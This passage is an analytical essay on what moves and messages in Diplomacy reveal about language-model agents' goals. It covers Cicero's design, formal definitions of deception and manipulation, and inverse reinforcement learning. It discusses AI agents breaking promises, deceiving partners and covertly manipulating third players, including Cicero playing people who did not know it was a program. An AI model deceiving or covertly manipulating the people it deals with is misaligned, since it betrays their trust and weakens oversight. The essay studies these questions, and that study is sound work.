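# Inferring an AI agent's goals and manipulation strategies from its play in multi-player negotiation games

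## Negotiation games and the claims made about the agents that play them

In a negotiation game, players talk, make agreements that nothing enforces, and then act, so both cooperation and betrayal can benefit a player. The best-known example is Diplomacy, a board game devised by Allan Calhamer in 1954, which AI researchers have used as a testbed for several decades. Most of their early programs either didn't negotiate or used a fixed code of formal proposals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English and finished in the top tenth of regular players in an online league. General-purpose language models now play as well. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) gave more than a dozen of them the rules, the state of the board and the messages so far, and asked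 them to negotiate and move. A model used this way is called a language-model agent.

When an agent converses, people tend to talk about what it thinks and intends. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions", and Duffy and colleagues credit their models with "sophisticated betrayal timing and long-term planning capabilities". Spectators go further and say that the agent knew what the others wanted, planned the betrayal or manipulated someone. These are claims about what goes on inside the agent, but the evidence for them is mostly what the agent did and wrote.

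### How Diplomacy works

Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who owns 18 supply centres wins outright. Players command armies and fleets, and each region can hold only one unit. Each turn, all players simultaneously submit an order for each of their units: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (for a fleet at sea) carry an army across the water.

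Every unit has the same strength, so when one unit attacks another, neither moves. If a second unit supports the attack, the defender must retreat or leave the board. The supporting unit may belong to another player. Its support fails if someone attacks it, which the publisher, Renegade Game Studios, calls "cutting" support. Players bargain because a power on its own can rarely get past a neighbour who defends properly.

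Before the spring and autumn moves, the players negotiate privately in pairs about anything they like, and no agreement is binding. In winter they count their centres and build or disband units to match. According to Renegade Game Studios, the only element of luck is the draw for countries. After that, the players' orders determine what happens on the board.

In this invented but legal Diplomacy position, language-model agents play every country, and it is an autumn turn in the middle of the game. Germany has armies in Belgium and the neighbouring Ruhr, while Munich, a German supply centre, is empty. England has a fleet in the North Sea, within reach of Belgium. France has an army in Burgundy, which borders Belgium, the Ruhr and Munich. France asks England to attack Belgium and promises its army's support, and England orders the attack. With that support, the attack will have a force of two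 against one defender if the German army in the Ruhr moves back to cover Munich.

When the orders are revealed, the French army moves into Munich, and the army in the Ruhr stays where it is and supports Belgium. The English fleet attacks Belgium with a strength of one against two and fails. France ends the year with an extra centre, while England gains nothing from the promise it received by letter.

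### Why seven players are harder to read than two

In chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an observer knows what each player wants, and talk has no value. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, almost any two have something to offer each other, and an ally one year may be an obstacle the next. If France helps England for three years and attacks in the fourth, its goal may have changed, or attacking may have become a better way to pursue the same goal.

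The privacy of the talks makes the problem worse. Seven players form 21 pairs, and each player sees only six of the 21 conversations. Suppose that on the same turn France had also written to Germany, truthfully, that an English fleet was about to attack Belgium. The warning would have given Germany a reason to keep its army in the Ruhr, beside Belgium and away from Munich. Read alongside this second letter, the promise to England looks different, because it helped cause the attack that France was warning about and so influenced Germany as well as England.

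Philosophers call a closely related kind of deception a "bogus disclosure". *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who believes the FBI is tapping his telephone and tells a friend a false time for a pick-up in order to mislead the agents he thinks are listening. The person deceived need not be the person spoken to. An observer who had only the letters between England and France would count one broken promise and miss Germany's part in the story.

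### Goals, forecasts and wants

The phrase "the agent's goal" can mean the goal the rules assign, the objective developers trained the agent on, or whatever the agent itself pursues. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

The rules leave a player's objective somewhat unclear. Renegade Game Studios' quick-start guide gives the object of the game as a solo victory, but the full rulebook lists four ways for a game to end, including a draw among all the survivors. Organisers add scoring systems of their own. Cicero's league games stopped at the end of 1908, and each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of its centre count, so final holdings of 12, 10, 8 and 4 would earn about 44, 31, 20 and 5 per cent. Duffy and colleagues instead add the years a player survives to the centres it holds, with a bonus for an early win, so one more year on the board is worth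 as much as one more centre. A weak player should therefore play cautiously under their formula, although it should gamble when only victory counts.

A training objective is the quantity that training adjusts a model to increase or decrease. For Cicero's dialogue model, this was the likelihood of messages that people had written in about 40,000 earlier games. An off-the-shelf language model has no training objective specific to Diplomacy. It gets the rules from its prompt, and the prompt's wording can change its play considerably. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompt three times, making it more warlike each time, and the final version claimed that holds have a "0% win rate". Over these rewrites, the share of hold orders from one model, Mistral-Small, fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. Someone who saw only the last batch of games might have attributed the aggression to the model's character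 rather than the prompt.

Neither the game's rules nor the training objective determines what the agent pursues, if it pursues anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that scores a point whenever the user keeps watching. The system can score equally well by showing what the user likes or by showing something addictive, so two very different policies can meet the same objective.

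Under their own test, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He would no longer want the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still want it if only the car's destruction were guaranteed. So he intended to get the money, and destroying the car was a side effect. To apply the test to the French case, one would guarantee that France gets Munich and see whether it still abandoned England.

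Ward and colleagues give two versions of the definition, one based on the agent's own picture of the world and the other on its behaviour alone. The two agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it keeps choosing the best action as circumstances change, and if it changes its behaviour only to benefit from the change. Language-model agents fall far short of that standard. In the benchmark games of Duffy and colleagues, the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the agents' orders as invalid.

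Claims about what an agent knows about the *other* players need similar care, because an agent can predict a player's move without modelling what that player wants. It can learn to expect the army in the Ruhr to support Belgium just from many games in which players supported a threatened centre. Cicero's planner uses predictions of this kind, which give a probability for each action a player might take. To model what another player wants, an agent must also have an internal representation of what that player is trying to get.

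Predictions based on a player's wants differ from predictions based on its usual moves when circumstances change but the wants stay the same. In Diplomacy, Germany may be guarding Belgium because it wants a foothold in the west, or because it wants to keep England off the Continent. Both wants lead to the same order this autumn. But if England offers to help Germany into Holland in exchange for Belgium, Germany accepts if it wants the foothold and refuses if it wants to keep England out. An agent that models what Germany wants can anticipate its answer even if nobody has made such an offer before, whereas a record of Germany's usual moves gives the agent much less to go on.

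Duffy and colleagues found that one model, Kimi-K2, played aggressively against weak opponents and with more restraint against strong ones. They interpreted this as a sign of "opponent modeling", and it may be, but a model that merely matched its tone to the letters it received, or to the number of units facing it, could behave the same way.

### Deception and manipulation

Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception therefore has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception also doesn't require a false statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that the ex has been ill for a fortnight, but leaves out that she went on a date with him the night before.

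*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) turned the traditional definition of deception into conditions on the behaviour of artificial agents. As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe the proposition. Here, an agent "believes" a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. The test for intention is the one used earlier to show that Bob was after the insurance money and not Alice's car.

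The worked example is a bluff. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. It either stands its ground or retreats, and an attacker sees this and decides whether to attack. The defender earns 2 points if it is not attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender means retreating. A weak defender that retreats reveals its type, is attacked and earns 1. If it stands its ground it earns 2, because strong defenders also stand their ground and the attacker does best not to attack. If the attack were certain not to come, the weak defender would retreat instead and earn 3, so it stood its ground in order to prevent the attack. The attacker also acted as if the defender were strong, which the defender did not believe, so all the conditions hold.

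This definition doesn't refer to anyone's thoughts, which makes it testable but also weaker than what most people mean when they make such an accusation. The program could try every possible setting of a game with one time-step, but Sahbane and colleagues concede that this exhaustive check might become intractable in larger games.

Other definitions are looser. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count any systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they list Cicero among their examples. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title, draws on studies of deception among animals and defines it as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the deceiver. An agent might promise support whenever asked, fully in line with its plans at that moment, and then drop the promise when a better move turns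 up. It may well be a deceiver under these looser definitions, but it is not one under the stricter definition, because it never disbelieved what it said. The stricter definition is closer to what players actually allege, which is that France intentionally caused England to believe something false that France did not itself believe.

Manipulation is covert, intentional influence over another player, and it can involve true statements chosen for their effect as well as false ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll and colleagues, maps notions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The warning to Germany is a good case for applying these axes because every word of it was true.

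France had an incentive, because the warning helped clear the way to Munich. Intent is harder to establish. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, but Ward and colleagues object that the precise meaning of this is unclear.

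Covertness is an awkward criterion for manipulation in a game where everybody expects scheming. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that is hidden from the user, but Diplomacy's rulebook states the objective. France hid from Germany only how it meant to use the warning. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but cautions that relying on it sometimes backfires. Harm also does little to separate manipulation from ordinary good play. Germany lost a centre, but players accept that risk when they join the game.

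### Four claims about one broken promise

Someone who says that the French agent "betrayed" England may be making any of four claims, here in rising order of strength.

| Claim | What it says of the French agent | What else would fit the same turn |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | It acts as if it had a goal. Treat it as a collector of supply centres, and Munich is the move to expect. | A different goal, such as crippling Germany, predicts the same move. |
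| Information | It carries a model of what England and Germany are trying to get. | It forecasts their orders from the usual run of play. |
| Use | That model drives its letters: it offered England help with Belgium because Belgium was what England was after. | It has such a model, but its letters follow the pattern of letters that players commonly write in such positions. |
| Purpose | It chose its letters to mislead England or to manipulate Germany. | It meant the promise when it wrote it, then noticed that Munich was open. |

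The ordering is not perfectly strict. Use includes information, because an agent must have a model before it can use it. But purpose could in principle rest on forecasts alone. An agent might choose a lie because it expects a certain order to follow, without any idea why its victim would give that order.

An agent can also break a promise by mistake. In the setup of Duffy and colleagues, a model that gives an invalid order can try again, and if that fails, the software makes the unit hold. Their count of broken promises includes failures to act, so it could include a hold caused by an invalid order. If the French army had stayed in Burgundy, an invalid order would have been as good an explanation as deliberate betrayal. The move into Munich is harder to explain as a mistake, but we can't tell from it when the agent decided to make it.

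The letters and orders in this example are black-box evidence, meaning moves, messages and other outputs collected without access to the model's internal computation. Such evidence can come from experiments as well as observation. Duffy and colleagues can freeze a game at a chosen turn and replay it between 30 and 120 times under altered conditions, so a researcher could hand France Munich in advance and count how often England then got its support. Black-box evidence is the right kind for the prediction claim, which concerns only behaviour, but the information and use claims concern what the agent contains and what effect those contents have.

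White-box evidence bears on those more directly. It comes from measuring or changing the model's internal components or its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A researcher might look for a pattern of activations that tracks Germany's aims, alter it, and see whether the warning to Germany changes. This requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, which developers do not always release. The two highest scorers in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark were o3 and Kimi-K2. Kimi-K2's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can examine its internals, but researchers outside OpenAI can study o3 only through its outputs.

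## What a record of moves and messages can establish in principle

Suppose an observer had every order and letter from a thousand of the French agent's games and wanted to work out its goal. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to help machines learn skills by watching experts and help scientists find out what natural systems are optimising.

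The theory usually assumes an observer who knows how the environment works and sees the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in positions that never came up. A spectator of Diplomacy has less to work with, because a game record contains only one choice for most positions. Duffy and colleagues' replays of a frozen turn come closer to showing a policy, but only for that turn. If even the theory's observer can't recover a goal, a longer transcript won't help.

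### Many goals fit the same play

Ng and Russell described every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state of the environment, T the table of probabilities that the policy leads from one state to another, and A the same table for some alternative action. If γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards and I is the identity matrix, then the long-run value of each state under the policy is V = (I − γT)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when (T − A)V ≥ 0 for every alternative action, which means that no single departure from the policy leads to better states on average.

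These inequalities define a region of possible rewards that always includes R = 0. If every reward is zero, no action is better than any other, so whatever the agent does is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this case aside, along with changes of scale. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, makes no difference to behaviour.

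They were more concerned with rewards that lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but would lead to different behavior elsewhere. In their example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes in that maze. It could be equally hard, even over a whole game, to tell a French agent that wants only Munich from one that also cares, a little less, about weakening Germany.

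### Planners, rewards and Occam's razor

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses the best action for its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They were interested in learning human preferences, but their argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The policy is then p(R), and the observer has to recover both R and p from it.

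Suppose, for example, that three agents play France in Diplomacy. The first wants supply centres and plans well. The second wants to lose supply centres but always picks the action that serves this aim worst. The third wants nothing and follows a fixed rule that produces the same letters and orders. All three behave identically in every position, so testing them in new positions can't distinguish them, whereas a new maze could show whether the agent valued y.

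For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with a reward what p would do with the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the two pairs produce the same policy. An agent with no goals can be represented by a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever reward it receives. The policy can also be explained by a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, paired with a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

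Choosing the simplest explanation, as most people would, doesn't rule out these contrived alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Any planner and reward that fit must generate the policy, so they can't be much simpler than the policy. The contrived pairs are hardly longer than the policy, because a few extra instructions build them from it. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity can't distinguish a reward from its negative.

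They also argued that the explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to include that difference. This part of the argument is a conjecture and can be challenged, because a long explanation may still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because the sign-reversed pair doesn't depend on it.

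Nobody seriously thinks that the French agent is trying to lose and failing. The fixed rule is harder to dismiss when the agent is a language model, which could have learned from its training text that friendly letters often come before an attack. (Whether following such a rule could amount to wanting something depends on one's philosophical account of desire.)

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer can't infer an agent's goals from observations alone, and also needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. They hoped that minimal assumptions, with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

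Later work supports part of that hope. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching an agent with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Their result assumes a particular kind of noisy rationality, in which the agent is more likely to choose better actions but not certain to.

Assuming noisy rationality misleads an observer, however, when an agent repeats the same mistake. Mistral-Small held its units often, and a new prompt reduced this, but an observer making that assumption would have taken the holds as a preference for staying put. In Diplomacy, the natural assumption is that the agent is trying, imperfectly, to score well under the rules it was given. This is reasonable for predicting moves, and it rules out an agent that wants to lose. But it can't be used as evidence that the agent has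 adopted the goal in its prompt, because the assumption already includes that.

### How beliefs and wants trade off

A negotiator's choices depend on what it expects others to do as well as on what it wants. Suppose France gives up a certain 3 points to offer England a deal. If England refuses, France gets nothing. France may value the deal at 5 and think England has an 80 per cent chance of accepting, or value it at 10 and put the chance at 40 per cent. The expected value is 4 either way, so France makes the same offer.

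France's estimate of the chance that England will accept an offer depends on what France thinks England wants. France puts the chance at 80 per cent if it thinks England is keen on the deal, and at 40 per cent if it thinks England is reluctant. An observer who sees only the offer can't tell which estimate France made. Asking France to choose between an offer worth 5 points with an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and one worth 10 points with a 40 per cent chance wouldn't help, because both average 4 points and an agent that cares only about expected points has no reason to prefer one.

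To separate what an agent believes from what it wants, an observer has to hold one of them fixed. If England were certain to accept and the quiet move were worth 7, a France that valued the deal at 5 would take the quiet move, while one that valued it at 10 would still make the offer. With enough such choices, an observer can in principle recover both beliefs and wants. Savage's theorem in decision theory derives a unique utility function and a unique set of beliefs from an agent's preferences. But the theorem requires the agent's ranking of all its options and assumes a strict rationality that most current systems lack, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. A game record contains only the option the agent chose. Richens and colleagues add that it may even be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random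 and needs neither.

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) shows how this limits an automated observer. It describes ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict other agents from their past behaviour. Some of those agents could see more of their surroundings than others. ToMnet easily distinguished blind agents from those that saw a three-by-three patch, but past behaviour gave it little basis for distinguishing a seven-by-seven view from a nine-by-nine one. Blind agents' actions couldn't reveal their preferences, so ToMnet relied on its prior expectation about what agents prefer.

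Even an observer who knows what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that has learned exactly how each of two treatments works in ordinary patients. It must then choose between them for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the data from ordinary patients. Under one, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI could hold either model, so its record doesn't show which treatment it would choose.

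Bellot and colleagues also worked out when past behaviour does rule out a choice. Loosely, it helps if the new condition was already common in the data. If Germany has often left Munich empty, France's earlier games are good evidence of what France will do the next time Germany leaves it empty, but weaker evidence of how France would treat a Germany instructed never to leave Munich.

### What the other players add

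When several agents respond to each other, the same goals can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose France and England each have a fleet near the English Channel. If both withdraw, each gains 3 points. A player that keeps its fleet in place gets 2 whatever the other does, and a player that withdraws alone gets 0. Each player should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Both withdrawing and both staying are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone.

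France should withdraw only if it thinks England is more than two-thirds likely to withdraw. So if France's fleet stays, France may want peace but doubt that England will withdraw, or it may care little for peace. England's choice also depends on what it expects France to do, and the observer can't see either player's expectations. With seven players and private talks, many more hidden expectations can affect a single order.

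Single-agent methods for inferring rewards evaluate a candidate reward by comparing the values of policies, but different equilibria of the same game can have different values. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore proposes the Nash gap, which measures how much players could gain by changing their own strategies. This makes inferring rewards a well-defined problem if the players are in equilibrium. Nobody has shown that language-model agents in Diplomacy are in equilibrium, and an agent that misjudges its neighbours may depart from it without having unusual goals.

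### A broken promise in numbers

The same difficulty arises when an observer tries to explain a broken promise. As an invented example, suppose the observer assigns probabilities to three explanations before looking at the evidence. The agent planned to deceive its partner (0.2), it meant the promise and then changed its mind (0.5), or its message never matched its plan because it wrote letters and orders without connecting them (0.3).

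The observer then sees the agent break the promise. If all three explanations predict this equally well, their probabilities don't change, and planned deceit stays at 0.2. A hundred similar betrayals wouldn't change the probabilities either if all three explanations predicted them equally well.

Now suppose the agent had already moved a unit into attacking position before making the promise. The observer thinks an agent would do this 80 per cent of the time if it planned to deceive, and 30 per cent of the time under either alternative. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.16, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.40. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

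| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of the early move | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned deceit | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Change of mind | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Message never matched the plan | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

The probability of planned deceit doubles but stays below 0.5. The same evidence would raise a prior of 0.05 to only about 0.12, and a prior of 0.5 to about 0.73. Two spectators with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same game and still disagree about whether the agent lied.

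The early move also has to favour one explanation over the others. France's army in Burgundy is weak evidence of deceit, because France could use it equally well to keep its promise to England or to attack Munich. A second French army in Tyrolia, which borders Munich but not Belgium, would be better evidence, although France might have sent it there to threaten Austria.

The figures of 0.8 and 0.3 are the hardest to obtain in practice. An observer can count how often an early move precedes a broken promise. But to estimate how often it precedes a *planned* one, the observer needs cases where someone already knows the agent's plan, and moves and messages alone don't provide these.

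### What varied situations can reveal

Observers can learn more about an agent's goals if they choose the situations it faces. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can freely set the environment's dynamics can recover an optimal agent's reward to any desired precision, except for its scale. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

The method first has the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the list of candidates each time, until it has found the best and the worst. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best, the value of that state is 70 per cent of the way from worst to best.

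Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. In their simulations, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze was still off by more than 5 points on some square. In the smaller maze with squares x and y, moving the walls showed that the agent would go to y when y was at most 4 steps away and x was at least 11, so y was rewarding after all.

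A Diplomacy researcher is in a similar position to the wall-builder. The researcher can change the starting position, the scoring or the other players, but can't dictate how a rival will respond to a message. Similar experiments can test whether an agent meant to bring about an outcome. Amin and Singh's guarantee also depends on the agent acting optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, the perverse planner and the fixed rule are possible explanations again, and they fit the new environments as well as the old.

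### When competence requires a model of the world

Other researchers try to recover what an agent knows. Richens and colleagues derive a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goal. They relate this to planning, which derives a policy from the environment and the goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from the policy and the environment.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. An observer who knows the agent's utility can infer from its choices how it thinks the world works. In the deal with England, suppose the observer knows that France values the deal at 10, and gradually raises the value of the quiet move. If France switches to the quiet move when its value passes 4, France must put the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent.

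Richens and Everitt (2024) formalized this reasoning in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody changes any part of its environment. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To decide well without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. They proved that, in almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, an observer can reconstruct the causes of the agent's success or failure from its choices under such changes. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

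The theorem requires that the agent cope with changes to every relevant variable and that the observer know the agent's utility. It also applies only where the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines the outcome. This is true of a weather forecaster but not of a negotiator, who writes letters to change what others do. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the theorem to a class of sequential decisions in which the agent's actions do affect its environment.

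Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment, including sequences such as "take Belgium, then Holland, then Munich". A goal's depth, n, is its number of steps. If the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth n, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For example, an agent that does at least 80 per cent as well as possible on every goal up to depth 51 must carry enough information for an observer to estimate the probability of an even-chance event to within about 0.11.

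An observer can infer the success rate an agent has learned for an action by giving it a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose one goal requires an attack to succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, and the other requires more than k successes. A competent agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches goals indicates the success rate it has learned. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method estimated the environment's transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

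They also found that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities. Even for far-sighted agents, the guarantee is weak for rare events. A trusted ally's sudden attack may be such an event, and a player could do well in most games with a poor estimate of its probability.

### Whether negotiation meets the conditions

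Negotiation fits the 2025 theorem badly. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, but a Diplomacy player can't read most of the messages or see what the other players want. It also assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to each result with the same probability, but players remember betrayals and respond differently afterwards. Including the whole history of the game in the state would fix this second problem, but it would break the assumption that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, because no sequence of moves can remove a betrayal from the history.

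Researchers have begun to relax some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers hidden information and chance, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers related theorems for decisions under uncertainty. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* drops the assumption that someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces. The agent then has to work this out from experience, and any knowledge of the environment must be in its memory. That is closer to Diplomacy, where players aren't told at the start whether an opponent is vindictive.

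The theorems also require more skill than anyone has demonstrated in these agents. Researchers can test a language model on a wide range of goals by changing its prompt, but they would have to show that it performs close to optimally across those goals. Ranking high in a league of other players doesn't establish that. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that planning errors can hide an agent's knowledge from their method, so an agent whose orders the game engine often rejects may know more than its play reveals.

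If an agent passed anyway, the 2025 method would recover probabilities, such as the chance that Germany supports Belgium after a certain letter. These would forecast Germany's orders without modeling what Germany wants. The earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt is more promising here because it covers hidden causes as well as visible events. If Germany's aim affects its orders, and those orders affect France's score, then an adaptable French agent has to take that aim into account as one of the causes.

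Researchers could test this by changing Germany's aim from gaining a foothold in the west to keeping England off the Continent, telling France about the change, and seeing whether France adjusts its offers before Germany moves. If France did this reliably across many aims, including unfamiliar ones, that would be good behavioural evidence for the information claim. One successful adjustment would be much weaker evidence, since France might have learned a suitable reply to that particular description.

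Even a complete result would show only that the policy contains certain information, not that the agent represents it internally. The theorems apply to any policy that performs well enough, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer who had recovered everything France knew about Germany would still have to find out whether France used that knowledge when it wrote its letters.

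## Cicero: what its design computes and what observers inferred from its games

Observers who infer a plan from an agent's play usually have no way to check it, but with Cicero they can compare it with the agent's design, which Meta published after building the system in 2022. One part of Cicero plans and another writes messages, whereas later language-model agents do both in one network. If someone claims that Cicero planned a betrayal, we can therefore ask which part could have planned it.

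Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 league games with five-minute negotiation turns. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and came second among the 19 players who played at least five games. Meta didn't tell the opponents that they were playing a program, so they read its messages as they would a person's. Only one voiced a suspicion, in a chat after a game.

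### How a plan becomes a letter

Cicero writes its messages with a dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Meta fine-tuned on nearly 13 million messages from human games. On its own, such a model writes what people tend to write in similar positions. To make the messages serve a plan, Bakhtin and colleagues gave the model an extra input called an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might ask for that support.

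Cicero's "intents" are narrower than the word suggests, because they don't include motives, feelings or a third player's orders. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding tone and third-party moves, but these would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

To train the dialogue model, Cicero's developers needed an intent for every human message, but the archive contained only the messages and the orders that followed. Those orders are poor labels for intent because players lie and change their minds. The developers therefore trained another model to predict, from a conversation, the orders the two players would give if they stopped talking at that point. They wanted this model to treat messages as honest, so they first removed the turns that looked most like lies from its training data.

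Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how they found turns with suspected lies. For each turn, a dialogue model estimated how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The team dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores. They also added invented lines to the end of each conversation in which both players said they had entered their orders. On 194 messages that the team labelled by hand, the predicted orders included the move under discussion 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the simplest version. Removing the suspected lies accounted for only the last four percentage points of that increase.

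So the "truthful" data shaped the labels, but the dialogue model still learned from messages by players who lied. Each label was meant to give the moves a message promised, even if its author then played different ones. The model learned to write messages that fit the plan it receives. If the planner had given it a false plan, it would presumably have written a convincing lie.

Cicero is mostly honest because the planner sends the dialogue model the orders that Cicero currently intends to play. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this design to promote honesty and coordination, although it risks revealing an attack to its victim. For the partner's half of the intent, the planner lists moves that the partner might well make and that a person might well propose, then picks the one that would benefit Cicero most. A message therefore reflects both Cicero's current plan and the move it is seeking from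 the partner.

Another model supplies the moves for later turns by imitating what people propose in similar situations. So Cicero can promise help next season without its planner having worked out any orders for that season.

The planner recomputes the intent whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and Cicero plays the latest version at the deadline. The published design has no step that sends a correction to players who heard an earlier version.

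### Forecasting moves without inferring wants

Cicero chooses its orders using a forecast of the other players' orders. The forecast starts from an imitation model, which uses the board, the recent orders and the conversation to estimate the probability that a human player would choose each action. Used alone, this model can be misled by false messages. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which it gave a 94 per cent chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. They then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The model now gave Belgium an 85 per cent chance. In human games, players usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the message raised the model's estimate for Belgium.

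Cicero corrects for this with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The human-imitation policy is τᵢ, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the player's policy departs from it. λ sets the size of the penalty for that departure. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to τᵢ(a) exp(uᵢ(a)/λ). As λ increases, this policy shifts from maximizing expected score toward imitating humans.

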